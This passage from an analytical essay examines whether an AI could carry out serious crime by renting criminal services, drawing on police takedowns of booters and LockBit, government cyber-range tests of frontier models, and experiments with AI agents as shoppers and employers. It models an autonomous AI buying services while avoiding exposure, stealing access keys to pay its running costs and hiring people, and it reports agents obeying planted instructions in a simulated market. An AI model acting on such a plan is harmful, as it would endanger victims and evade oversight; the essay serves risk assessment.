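Winning back customers was harder. Operators announced their booters' new addresses on the messaging app Telegram, but customers who did not follow the right channel had to search for them. A popular directory of booters closed after the December seizures, and search engines showed mostly news and legal warnings. About 653,000 internet addresses connected to the warning page, three quarters of them through only one seized booter, so many customers may not have known of another. Operators of returning booters also asked customers to register again because they had erased their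 logs for safety.

But website visits are a rough measure of a booter's business, because some visitors never pay and some heavy users order attacks through software without opening the site. One such user kept ordering three-hour attacks on a few victims from a seized booter months after it had stopped working. The researchers think this user was probably a reseller, whose own customers may have been paying for attacks that never happened.

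Most buyers lost little money, because subscriptions were cheap and some booters that came back online added extra days to make up for the interruption. The delay might have mattered more to buyers who needed an attack at a set time, such as a pupil trying to disrupt an exam.

### Warnings, arrests and advertisements

Police can also use a seller's records to find customers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes several cases. After someone leaked Lizard Stresser's customer database in 2015, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks and visited about 50 others who had registered. In a December 2016 operation against booter users, police in 13 countries made 34 arrests and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects. When police seized another large booter in April 2018, Europol said that 250 of the booter's British users would receive visits or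 warnings.

Collier and colleagues compared how different police actions affected the number of attacks. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. The closure of the booter section of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, reduced attacks for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which led to three arrests and the seizure of 15 web addresses, reduced attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath*, which shares some researchers with the earlier study, later put the recovery from that operation at about six weeks.

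Advertisements may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements that told people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. For six months attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks on other countries rose. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after it ended. Something else may have held down the British figures, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. But many booter customers wrongly believe that the service is legal, so a warning could plausibly put some of them off. Booters encouraged this belief with their own advertisements, and Krebs on Security (2020) reports that the agency's campaign competed directly with those advertisements.

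Later operations combined these methods. In July 2024 the National Crime Agency took over a booter responsible for tens of thousands of attacks a week, directed its users to a copy of the site and told them police had collected their data. In December 2024 police seized 27 more booters, arrested three administrators and identified 300 users for further action. The National Crime Agency said British users would face arrest or a warning, depending on what they had done. According to CNews, the police action against the Kimwolf botnet in March 2026 did not ease the problem of denial-of-service attacks.

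### LockBit's broken promises

Ransomware affiliates have more to lose than booter customers, because they face long prison sentences and may be waiting for large ransoms. British, American and other police targeted LockBit in Operation Cronos, partly to make affiliates afraid to work with it.

Police had secretly infiltrated LockBit's systems before they announced the operation on 20 February 2024. They took control of the site where LockBit published stolen data and used it that week to publish information about LockBit. According to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026), they exposed nearly 200 affiliates there. In a later message, quoted in *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), the National Crime Agency told affiliates that it had obtained every affiliate's username, the negotiations with victims,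 the payments to LockBit's administrator and records of which affiliate had attacked which victim.

Police also found stolen data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it. Affiliates had not known that LockBit kept the data, according to the same article. This was a serious problem for them, because an affiliate who demands money for deleting data depends on the supplier to delete it.

The operation also did direct damage. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reports that police took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates and authorities froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts linked to LockBit. Two people were in custody in Poland and Ukraine. Police obtained more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files, a total that later rose above 2,500. A victim who received a working key no longer had to pay for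 one, so some affiliates presumably lost ransoms they were still negotiating.

LockBit's administrator was so confident of his anonymity that he offered 10 million dollars to anyone who could reveal his identity. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named and sanctioned him, and the United States offered up to 10 million dollars for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

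### What LockBit's customers did next

LockBit was back online about a week after the takedown, but many of its customers left. By May 2024 it had 69 active affiliates, compared with 194 identified before the takedown, and its average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent, according to the National Crime Agency. The agency led the operation and has an interest in showing that it worked, but *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) also cites an estimate by Chainalysis that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80 per cent.

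LockBit's administrator struggled to reassure affiliates, partly because criminal forums had banned him, according to Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath*. He also padded the new leak site with old victims and victims of other groups' ransomware.

The LockBit database that leaked in May 2025 shows who was still working with the group. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit had labelled 62 of its 75 accounts "newbie". At least seven accounts had usernames similar to those of affiliates from before the police operation, and others may have returned under new names. The leak again exposed the details of those who stayed, including passwords that LockBit had stored unencrypted. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware* concluded from the leak that LockBit had only two or three very successful affiliates left.

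LockBit then stopped publishing new victims for a time, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025). It launched a new version of its ransomware in September 2025, and researchers identified at least a dozen LockBit-branded attacks that month. Half of them used an older version that had leaked in 2022, so criminals with no connection to the group may have carried them out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers*.

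LockBit claimed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest total of any group, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). That was about 8 per cent of all the victims that ransomware groups listed, down from 20 to 30 per cent before the takedown. Some of the claims may be recycled or invented, as they were in 2024. About a fifth of the victims were in the United States, compared with more than half in earlier years, perhaps because LockBit now avoids countries whose police pursue it.

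Ransomware as a whole kept growing. Groups claimed to have hit 2,122 victims in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 977 in the quarter when police took over LockBit. Affiliates clearly had other suppliers to choose from. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that 61 new groups appeared in the year to March 2026. Check Point Research says affiliates scatter after a takedown and join surviving groups.

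An affiliate who can break into networks keeps that skill when he changes suppliers. One man who had reportedly worked for LockBit and several other suppliers left his latest supplier over an unpaid commission of about 48,000 dollars and founded his own group. The group claimed 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026. A novice who depended on LockBit for almost everything would have had much less to offer a new supplier. Affiliates of KillSec, whose servers police seized in September 2026, may now face the same difficulty.

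### Suppliers that many gangs share

Police can disrupt several gangs at once by attacking a supplier they share. Operation Endgame, a continuing international campaign, works partly in this way. *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) describes the campaign's June 2026 action against SocGholish, a group that gave other criminals access to infected computers.

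SocGholish broke into ordinary websites and made them show visitors a false warning that their software was out of date. Anyone who installed the "update" added their computer to a botnet, which other criminals, including the Russian group Evil Corp, used to deliver malware and ransomware. Police and their partners took down 106 servers and web addresses and cleaned up infections on 15,000 websites.

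This supplier would find it harder to recover than a booter that lost its address, because it would have to break into thousands of websites again. Police also told the websites' owners to change their passwords and update their software, although some will surely ignore the advice. Cleaning up infections matters because they can outlast a takedown. *Assessing the Aftermath* notes that millions of computers remained infected years after researchers took control of Conficker, one of the largest botnets.

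Palmer's article appeared the day after the announcement, too early to show how long the botnet's customers went without it. Some of the people affected may never have heard of SocGholish, because an affiliate who buys access from a broker may not know where the broker gets it. The laundering service AudiA6 also had many customers, so its closure in the same month affected several gangs at once.

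### When the seller is the police

Police sometimes run a service themselves. After they seized the anonymous marketplace AlphaBay in 2017, many of its customers moved to a rival, Hansa, which Dutch police already controlled. About a decade earlier, the FBI ran the servers of DarkMarket, a forum for stolen card details. It later secretly operated ANOM, an encrypted phone service for criminals, and read its customers' messages.

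Before the December 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency set up websites that looked like ordinary booters, expecting customers of the seized ones to move to them. Anyone who registered saw a warning. The agency said that police would contact British users and that it was passing other users' details to police abroad, according to The Record. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but most of the interest lasted only about a week. The agency revealed the operation in March 2023 to make customers wonder whether the next booter they tried was also a police site.

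Some users became more cautious. Members of Hack Forums warned one another about the fake sites, and their posts showed more fear of arrest than five years earlier, when many had thought British police couldn't catch them. But there were few such posts, and people who post on a forum may not be typical customers.

A buyer can guard against fraud by placing a small order first or choosing a seller with a long record of deliveries. Neither precaution protects him from police, who can take over a market after it has earned its reputation. Hansa kept trading under police control, so a customer who received his goods had no reason to suspect that anyone else was reading his messages. Buying repeatedly from a trusted seller can even put him at greater risk, because each order adds to the records police will find if they seize the service.

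### The chance of finishing unexposed

These risks add up if a plan needs several purchases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each purchase succeeds with probability *s* and exposes the buyer to police with probability *d*. Otherwise it fails harmlessly and he tries again. The chance that he obtains one service before being exposed is

*s* / (*s* + *d*)

If the purchases are independent, his chance of obtaining *n* services unexposed is

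(*s* / (*s* + *d*))^*n*

| Success per purchase | Exposure per purchase | Chance of 5 services unexposed | Chance of 20 services unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 93% | 75% |
| 70% | 3% | 81% | 43% |
| 70% | 10% | 51% | 7% |
| 20% | 3% | 50% | 6% |

With a 3 per cent risk of exposure, a buyer who needs five services will probably get them all, but one who needs twenty is more likely to be exposed before getting them all. If sellers are unreliable, as in the last row, a buyer who needs only five services has an even chance of being exposed.

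The evidence helps little in choosing a realistic value for *d*. The six people arrested after the Lizard Stresser leak were about 3 per cent of its 176 paying subscribers, but that is a share of customers, not purchases, and most subscribers presumably lived outside Britain. Police obtained records on all of LockBit's known affiliates, but a username doesn't necessarily identify a person.

The purchases may also not be independent. If a buyer gets all twenty services from one seller, a single seizure could expose every order, but none will be exposed if that seller escapes the police. Exposure can also come long after the purchase, which may not matter to someone who wanted to take a school offline for one morning but matters a great deal to a buyer that depends on rented servers. An AI buyer might lose those servers and the accounts that pay for them.

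None of this has to shrink the market. Suppose a hundred customers each try to make twenty purchases and police expose 57 of those customers. If 57 newcomers replace them, the number of attacks may stay the same. *Assessing the Aftermath* could not follow individual customers from one booter to another, so the recovery it found may include many new people. New customers can keep a seller in business, but they don't help a buyer who is exposed after twelve purchases and still needs eight more.

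## Which services would an AI still need to buy?

An AI that could do part of a crime itself would need to buy less, and so would run less risk of being defrauded or exposed. The third premise, that the markets sell what an AI would lack, therefore depends on what AI systems can already do. The best evidence is about breaking into computer networks, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models by having them attack simulated company networks.

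### Thirty-two steps

In AISI's main test in early 2026, an attacker had to complete 32 steps to take full control of a network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

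Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better on this network. But in 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second network that no model had completed before.

Both networks were easy targets. They had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also gave the models access to the network at the start, which is roughly what an initial access broker sells. The models then did the work inside the network, which affiliates usually have to do themselves even after renting ransomware and buying access.

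### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a harder test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The new network had much stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately left a way through it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the test.

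| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | 429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. For comparison, two of the services in *Hack for Hire* offered to break into a single Gmail account for about 385 dollars. That is a different job, since it usually involves tricking the account's owner as well as getting past Google's defences.

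The simulation was easier to attack than a real company in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. AISI had meant the models to begin outside, but a configuration error let them reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords, so this test too skipped part of the break-in.

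Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. But he warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

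A separate test gives better evidence of whether an AI could break in without help. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave models real software and hardware to attack, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system. An AI that can find such flaws may not need a broker. But Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top category. It also did no better than its predecessor in tests of evasion, where both succeeded about half the time, so it might get into a network but struggle to stay there unnoticed.

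### Models that anyone can download

The public versions of OpenAI's models have safeguards, and the company can cut off a customer who misuses them. No company has that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. One model sometimes refused a task, but safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who simply asked again.

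The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, arguing that small open models, especially when several work together, are just as good as those of the big companies. AISI's measurements of individual models don't support this, but a lag of months is little comfort to defenders. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

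### Ransomware by people who could not write it

If AI can write attack software, people with little skill can sell that software as well as use it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone with little skill had used its model to build ransomware and had sold it to other criminals. The ransomware group FunkSec also appeared to have little technical ability, but in 2024 it briefly became the most prolific in the world. The security company Check Point found that AI had generated much of the group's code, according to the Global Initiative, which researches organised crime.

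These cases don't establish that the ransomware was any good. Rankings of ransomware groups often rely on the victims they claim, and LockBit padded its list. But if a novice can produce ransomware with a chatbot, his customers have less reason to pay him, since they could use the chatbot themselves, and an AI buyer would have even less reason.

### What forum members said about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for wider changes in the trade. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI-related words, and kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and analysed 3,203 closely. One researcher read more than 20,000 others.

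The researchers' title names two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person uses an AI system to do the work of a criminal gang, and so needs few of the suppliers they would otherwise hire. In "vibercrime", chatbots help people write code, but the business stays much the same. The researchers concluded that even "vibercrime" might exaggerate what had happened by the end of 2025.

Beginners got little from AI because they did not know enough to correct its mistakes, and they could get ready-made scripts without it. Experienced programmers saved some time on ordinary tasks. Many people asked for free access to chatbots advertised as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone reported using them successfully. People who claimed to have developed one of these chatbots said it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Tricks for getting past the safeguards of mainstream models usually stopped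 working within a week. AI was most useful in schemes that already relied on automation and earned little, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising money.

Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that would set up servers, run booters, manage botnets or cash out. They argue that if such tools worked, someone would have been selling them or at least sharing guides. But the market could also be missing because AI tools worked so well that criminals needed no specialist to provide them. When forum members asked for AI bots that could browse websites, others told them to use the AI companies' own products. Members' complaints make it more likely that AI was useless for these jobs in those years, at least on open forums. The researchers could not see invitation-only groups or private conversations.

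### A different account in July 2026

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the obstacles to criminals' use of AI, including restricted access and high costs, had begun to fall. In one case, a single hacker used AI agents to carry out most of a ransomware attack, including the data theft and the negotiation. One agent rewrote a piece of attack code in 31 seconds. An analyst at Sysdig, the security company that described the attack, thought someone with no ransomware skills could do the same. In another case, a lone attacker did in 72 hours what would normally have taken weeks.

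An analyst at another company questioned the ransomware case, saying that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom and did not encrypt the victim's data in a way that would have allowed recovery. If he is right, the agents managed a difficult break-in, but the attacker could not have collected a ransom or restored the data in exchange for one.

Hughes and colleagues studied what ordinary forum members said up to the end of 2025, whereas Axios reported a few attacks from the following summer and relied mainly on security companies that sell protection against such attacks. Both found that criminals mostly used mainstream models, and both include the advice "don't panic". They disagree about how much AI helps novices. The forum discussions suggest that it mainly helps people who already have skills, while Sysdig's analyst thought it could replace those skills.

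Later events support Axios's account of how widely attackers use AI. In July 2026 a developer published a free tool that lets AI models plan and carry out break-ins, supposedly for authorised security testing. The FBI warned on 13 November that various attackers had used it since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework*. South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations, mostly with this tool, and stealing about 8.2 million records, iAfrica reports. The developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. Hughes and colleagues had expected this kind of secondary market to emerge if AI made a real difference.

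The same events are weaker evidence on the disagreement about skill. The FBI said that the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA. But its known users included Chinese espionage groups, which presumably had their own experts. The fastest intrusions gained high-level access in less than three hours, but IBTimes Australia notes that this was a best case and that some victims lacked basic protections. Many attacks may also have failed. In one campaign, attackers tried to break into the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a software company, and researchers confirmed at least 162 break-ins. Published figures for another group range from nine to about 140 compromised organisations.

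The later evidence also weakens a more hopeful finding by Hughes and colleagues that safeguards were slowing criminals down. Attackers mostly connected the tool to Chinese models, which were cheap and had no noticeable safeguards when a user described the work as security testing.

### Six gaps

An AI that wanted to commit a serious crime might lack any of six things. For each, the table compares what leading models can supply when their safeguards are off to what people already sell.

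| Gap | Can a current model supply it? | Does the market supply it? | How reliable is the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mostly | Yes, sometimes for a few dollars | Mixed: malware needs constant upkeep, and some kits steal for their authors |
| Infrastructure | It can manage servers but must rent or steal them | Yes, from legal and criminal sellers | Good for short jobs, untested over a year |
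| Access to networks | Sometimes, mainly where defences are weak | Yes, from brokers and hackers for hire | Poor for a chosen, defended target; unknown for brokers |
| Money handling | It can send cryptocurrency but needs someone's name to use a bank | Yes, from launderers and money mules | Often good until a bank or the police step in |
| Legal identity | No, though it can make false pictures and video | Pictures easily, genuine documents rarely | Unknown for pictures; high for Beard's passports until police caught him |
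| Physical presence | No | Yes, through couriers, mules and ordinary jobs | Known only from individual cases |

A technically capable AI might fill some of these gaps by stealing. Amazon detected a campaign in which attackers used an AI tool to steal customers' access keys for paid AI models. According to The Vanguard USA, the attackers then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. People ran this campaign, but an AI could presumably do the same to cover its own running costs. It would have to keep finding new keys, because owners can cancel the stolen ones once they notice the bills.

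Stealing or faking an identity is harder. Another campaign that Amazon detected used live fake video against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. This goes beyond the still pictures that OnlyFake sold, but the attempt doesn't show that the video passed the checks. Even a perfect fake would give the AI only an account that the exchange could close. The AI could not then go to court to recover the money, because it would have to produce an account holder who doesn't exist.

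The table has no strong evidence that physical presence can be bought. The Latvian courier who took instructions by phone shows that a stranger will sometimes carry cash for an employer he has never met. The murder-for-hire sites sold physical violence for years but never delivered it. Most jobs fall between carrying cash and committing violence, and nobody has measured how often people hired remotely for criminal errands complete them.

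### The services that depend on people

The evidence that renting works is strongest for technical services such as booters, which researchers have tested most thoroughly, but a capable AI would need these least. It mainly lacks a legal name and a body, which it can get only through people. Those people can keep the money, refuse to go on or talk to the police.

One reply is that criminals already spend most of their money on a human service, since *Plug and Prey?* found that cash-out made up about 93 per cent of spending on crime components. But many of those listings were only for card numbers or guides. The laundering networks that moved billions of dollars are better evidence that some customers can hire people to handle money on a large scale, even if mules remain a bottleneck in part of the trade. They don't show how often a new customer gets his money back.

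Transaction cost economics suggests that an AI could most easily buy help from people who are easy to replace. It would lose little if a mule who forwards one payment disappeared. The person who signs the lease on a building full of its servers is much harder to replace and could demand more money every year. The trade in mules is good evidence that strangers will do small, separate jobs, but we can learn little from it about whether an AI could find someone to hold property for it.

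An AI might also rent technical services that it could build. A model that could write a botnet's software would still lack the two million hijacked devices that made the Kimwolf botnet useful. A booter's customers paid about 14 cents an attack, so an AI that wanted to take a school offline for ten minutes might find a subscription cheaper than building its own botnet.

But every extra purchase adds to the risk of exposure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plan needs 17 technical services and three that depend on people. Every purchase succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and exposes the buyer 3 per cent of the time if the service is technical and 10 per cent if it depends on people. The chance of obtaining all 20 services unexposed is

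(0.7/0.73)^17 × (0.7/0.8)^3 ≈ 0.33

If the AI did the technical work itself, it would need only the three human services, and the chance would rise to 67 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because someone might detect the AI while it did that work.

A less capable AI would have more reason to rent technical services. One of the open-weight models that AISI tested kept pace with a leading model for the first 11 steps of the 32-step attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they cannot sustain a long plan. An AI that lacks hacking skill could pay someone else to do the difficult step, but one that cannot sustain a long plan would probably struggle to manage its suppliers too.

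## How would an AI fare as a customer?

An AI that wanted to hire a money mule or rent a botnet would face the same sellers and the same frauds as any other newcomer. The argument's fourth premise is that an AI could meet the conditions of purchase. A buyer needs money, a seller willing to deal, a way to judge the goods, some hold over a seller who doesn't deliver, and a way to carry on if the police find out. A human newcomer is the fairest comparison, because an established criminal has partners and a reputation that neither newcomer has.

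Researchers and companies have tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as shopkeepers, shoppers, employers and persuaders. These tests took place in legal or simulated settings, so much of what follows about criminal sellers is conjecture.

| Condition | Human newcomer | AI buyer | Evidence about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having money | Wages or savings, and a bank account | Can run a small business once people supply money and accounts | Measured in legal trade |
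| Finding sellers | Searches, forums and friends | Can search in many languages but often takes the first offer | Offers measured in a simulation, the rest conjecture |
| Being accepted | No reputation, but may know someone or meet a seller | No reputation or acquaintances, but persuasive in writing | Persuasion measured, acceptance conjecture |
| Judging quality | Easy to cheat | Weaker models are easy to cheat, stronger ones less so | Measured in a simulation |
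| Enforcing delivery | Can complain, expose the seller or, rarely, use violence | Can complain or expose the seller | Conjecture |
| Surviving exposure | May go to prison | Cannot go to prison but may lose its servers and money | Conjecture |

### Money to start with

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. In the second phase, the agent had newer models, better software for tracking orders, and instructions to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then mostly made a profit.

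The agent still made bad decisions when people pressured it. It agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, and backed out only when an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. It also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Anthropic had added a second agent to manage it, but that agent approved about eight requests for leniency towards customers for every one it refused. A human still had to check each purchase.

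Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the shop, later gave an agent called Luna 100,000 dollars and a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The news site blooloop reports that Luna also received a company credit card, a phone number and an email address. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which Andon Labs' founders thought unlikely.

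People gave these agents their first money and accounts, but an AI buyer with no human behind it would have to get both itself. It might earn cryptocurrency through freelance work or steal some, but success in a shop that someone else has paid for is weak evidence that it could. It might not need much money, since booters were cheap to use and even LockBit's affiliate programme was cheap to join. A human newcomer can often pay such sums from his wages, but this gives him only a limited advantage.

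### Too many sellers

An AI could read criminal forums in Russian, Chinese and German without a translator, and could keep looking for months. That could turn up more sellers, but it is less clear whether the AI would find a better one.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents bought meals or building work from businesses that other agents ran. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each buyer had to find a business that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price. The researchers scored a purchase as

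*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *V* is what the customer would pay to have the need met, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set *V* at twice the average price.

When the researchers gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, the total score fell for most models. It fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (with little time to reason) and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list, and often the wrong ones.

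The agents also rarely compared offers. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never accepted the third. This habit would lose them money in a criminal market, where a ripper can reply at once and promise anything because he doesn't intend to deliver. These models are now old, and a newer agent told to wait for five offers might do much better.

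### Bad goods and bad prices

Some of the simulated businesses tried to manipulate the buyers. They claimed false awards, invented satisfied customers or said that rival restaurants had given people food poisoning. Others put text in their descriptions that looked like instructions to the buyer's AI, such as an order to always choose their restaurant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this manipulation, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two smaller models did badly, and the false instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. A human buyer can fall for a fake review, but he won't obey a sentence in an advertisement just because it looks like an order from his employer. AI buyers therefore have a weakness that human customers lack, though it was much smaller in the stronger models.

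Agents also differ in how well they bargain. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of 100 dollars each. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel trials, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, buyers with the stronger model paid 2.45 dollars less on average, about 12 per cent of the mean price. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair, so they apparently did not notice the disadvantage.

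Overpaying by 12 per cent is a smaller problem than buying from the wrong person. Under the scoring rule in *Magentic Marketplace*, a buyer who pays the average price *P* and gets what he needs with probability *f* gains, on average,

2*Pf* − *P* = *P*(2*f* − 1)

If *f* is 0.7, the gain is 0.4*P*. Overpaying by 12 per cent reduces it to 0.28*P*, and a fall in *f* from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces it to 0.2*P*. An AI that bargained poorly but could recognise a ripper would do better than a good bargainer that could not recognise one.

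Neither experiment closely resembles a criminal market. The employees in *Project Deal* were colleagues who had no reason to cheat one another, and the simulated restaurants always delivered what the buyers ordered. Someone buying hijacked computers can't easily judge their quality beforehand, may deal with the same sellers repeatedly, and risks having a seller disappear. An agent's record in ordering food is weak evidence of how it would handle those conditions.

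### Can an AI talk its way in?

Booters accept anyone who pays, but more selective services want a deposit, a record on criminal forums or an introduction. An AI could pay the deposit and could easily write enough forum posts to raise its rank. An introduction would be harder to get because the AI has no old friends or prison acquaintances to vouch for it, though most human newcomers don't either.

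An AI might persuade a reluctant seller to make an exception. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, each participant discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human. Elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

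In later conversations on the same questions, AI also did better than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a one-pound bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a conversation on another subject, talking to the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

An AI passing as human would have to give up some of this advantage. The AI in the study normally sent replies of almost 300 words in less than a second, while human debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only matched debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it. That would still make it a very persuasive customer by ordinary standards.

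However, people who change their minds about a policy risk nothing, and the charity's donors gave up at most a pound, whereas a launderer who accepts the wrong customer may go to prison. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test AI against experienced negotiators or salespeople, who may resemble successful criminals more than debaters do. The effects also mostly wore off. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A mule who agreed in one conversation to keep an account open for a year might need persuading again.

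A seller could insist on a phone call, which would once have excluded an AI. But Luna interviewed job applicants and instructed painters by phone, so a call may no longer be much of an obstacle. A meeting in person is still an obstacle unless the AI sends someone, and that person then learns about the deal.

### Work that people actually did

The clearest evidence that people will do physical work for an AI comes from Andon Labs. Its AI agent Luna found painters on a review site, used gig workers to build the shop and hired two full-time employees to run it. At a café the company opened in Sweden, an AI agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, held interviews and made the offer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

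Andon Labs, a company run by humans, formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. They might not have accepted the same job from a customer who gave no name or address and paid in cryptocurrency. Much of this account also comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in showing that its agents work.

The legal marketplace where AI agents can post tasks for people is closer to what an AI buyer would use. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after it opened. The site reported 539,000 registered workers by then, but it listed only 37 tasks as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker.

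The 303 tasks offered 12,049 positions, because some requesters wanted hundreds of people to do the same thing. Mehta and Deshkumar report conflicting figures for how many of these the requesters filled, but even the higher one, 295, is 2.4 per cent of the total. A filled position means that the requester chose someone, not necessarily that the person did the work or got paid. The median task had 29 applications, so a lack of willing workers doesn't explain the low rate.

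By the end of May the site had grown, but requesters still cancelled many tasks. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, all but one from this site, and found that requesters had cancelled 531 of them. He could not see how many workers had finished a job. Two rival sites were nearly empty.

The listings also don't show how often the customer was an AI. About a third of the tasks in February arrived through channels meant for software. Some accounts posted new tasks less than a minute apart, and a few told workers to send results straight to a program. But people can use those channels too. In May, only 72 of the 779 listings that described real tasks carried a label linking them to an agent or bot, and those came under just 20 names. Users or the site supplied the labels, and nobody has verified them.

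These figures suggest that an AI could easily find applicants for small jobs, but they don't show how often it would get the job done.

### When the seller doesn't deliver

Unlike a human customer, an AI can't credibly threaten a seller with violence. This matters less online, because most buyers don't know where the seller lives. Their usual remedy is to complain on the forum, which an AI could do too. It might be good at forum trials, since these depend on written evidence.

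Physical work is harder to check. On the marketplace for AI agents, YeckehZaare found that 37 per cent of tasks required a photograph as proof and 27 per cent a video. Of the tasks with an agent or bot label, 75 per cent involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of those with a human label, though a handful of requesters could account for the difference. A photograph may show that a courier delivered a parcel, but it does little to show that he didn't open it, copy the contents or mention it to anyone.

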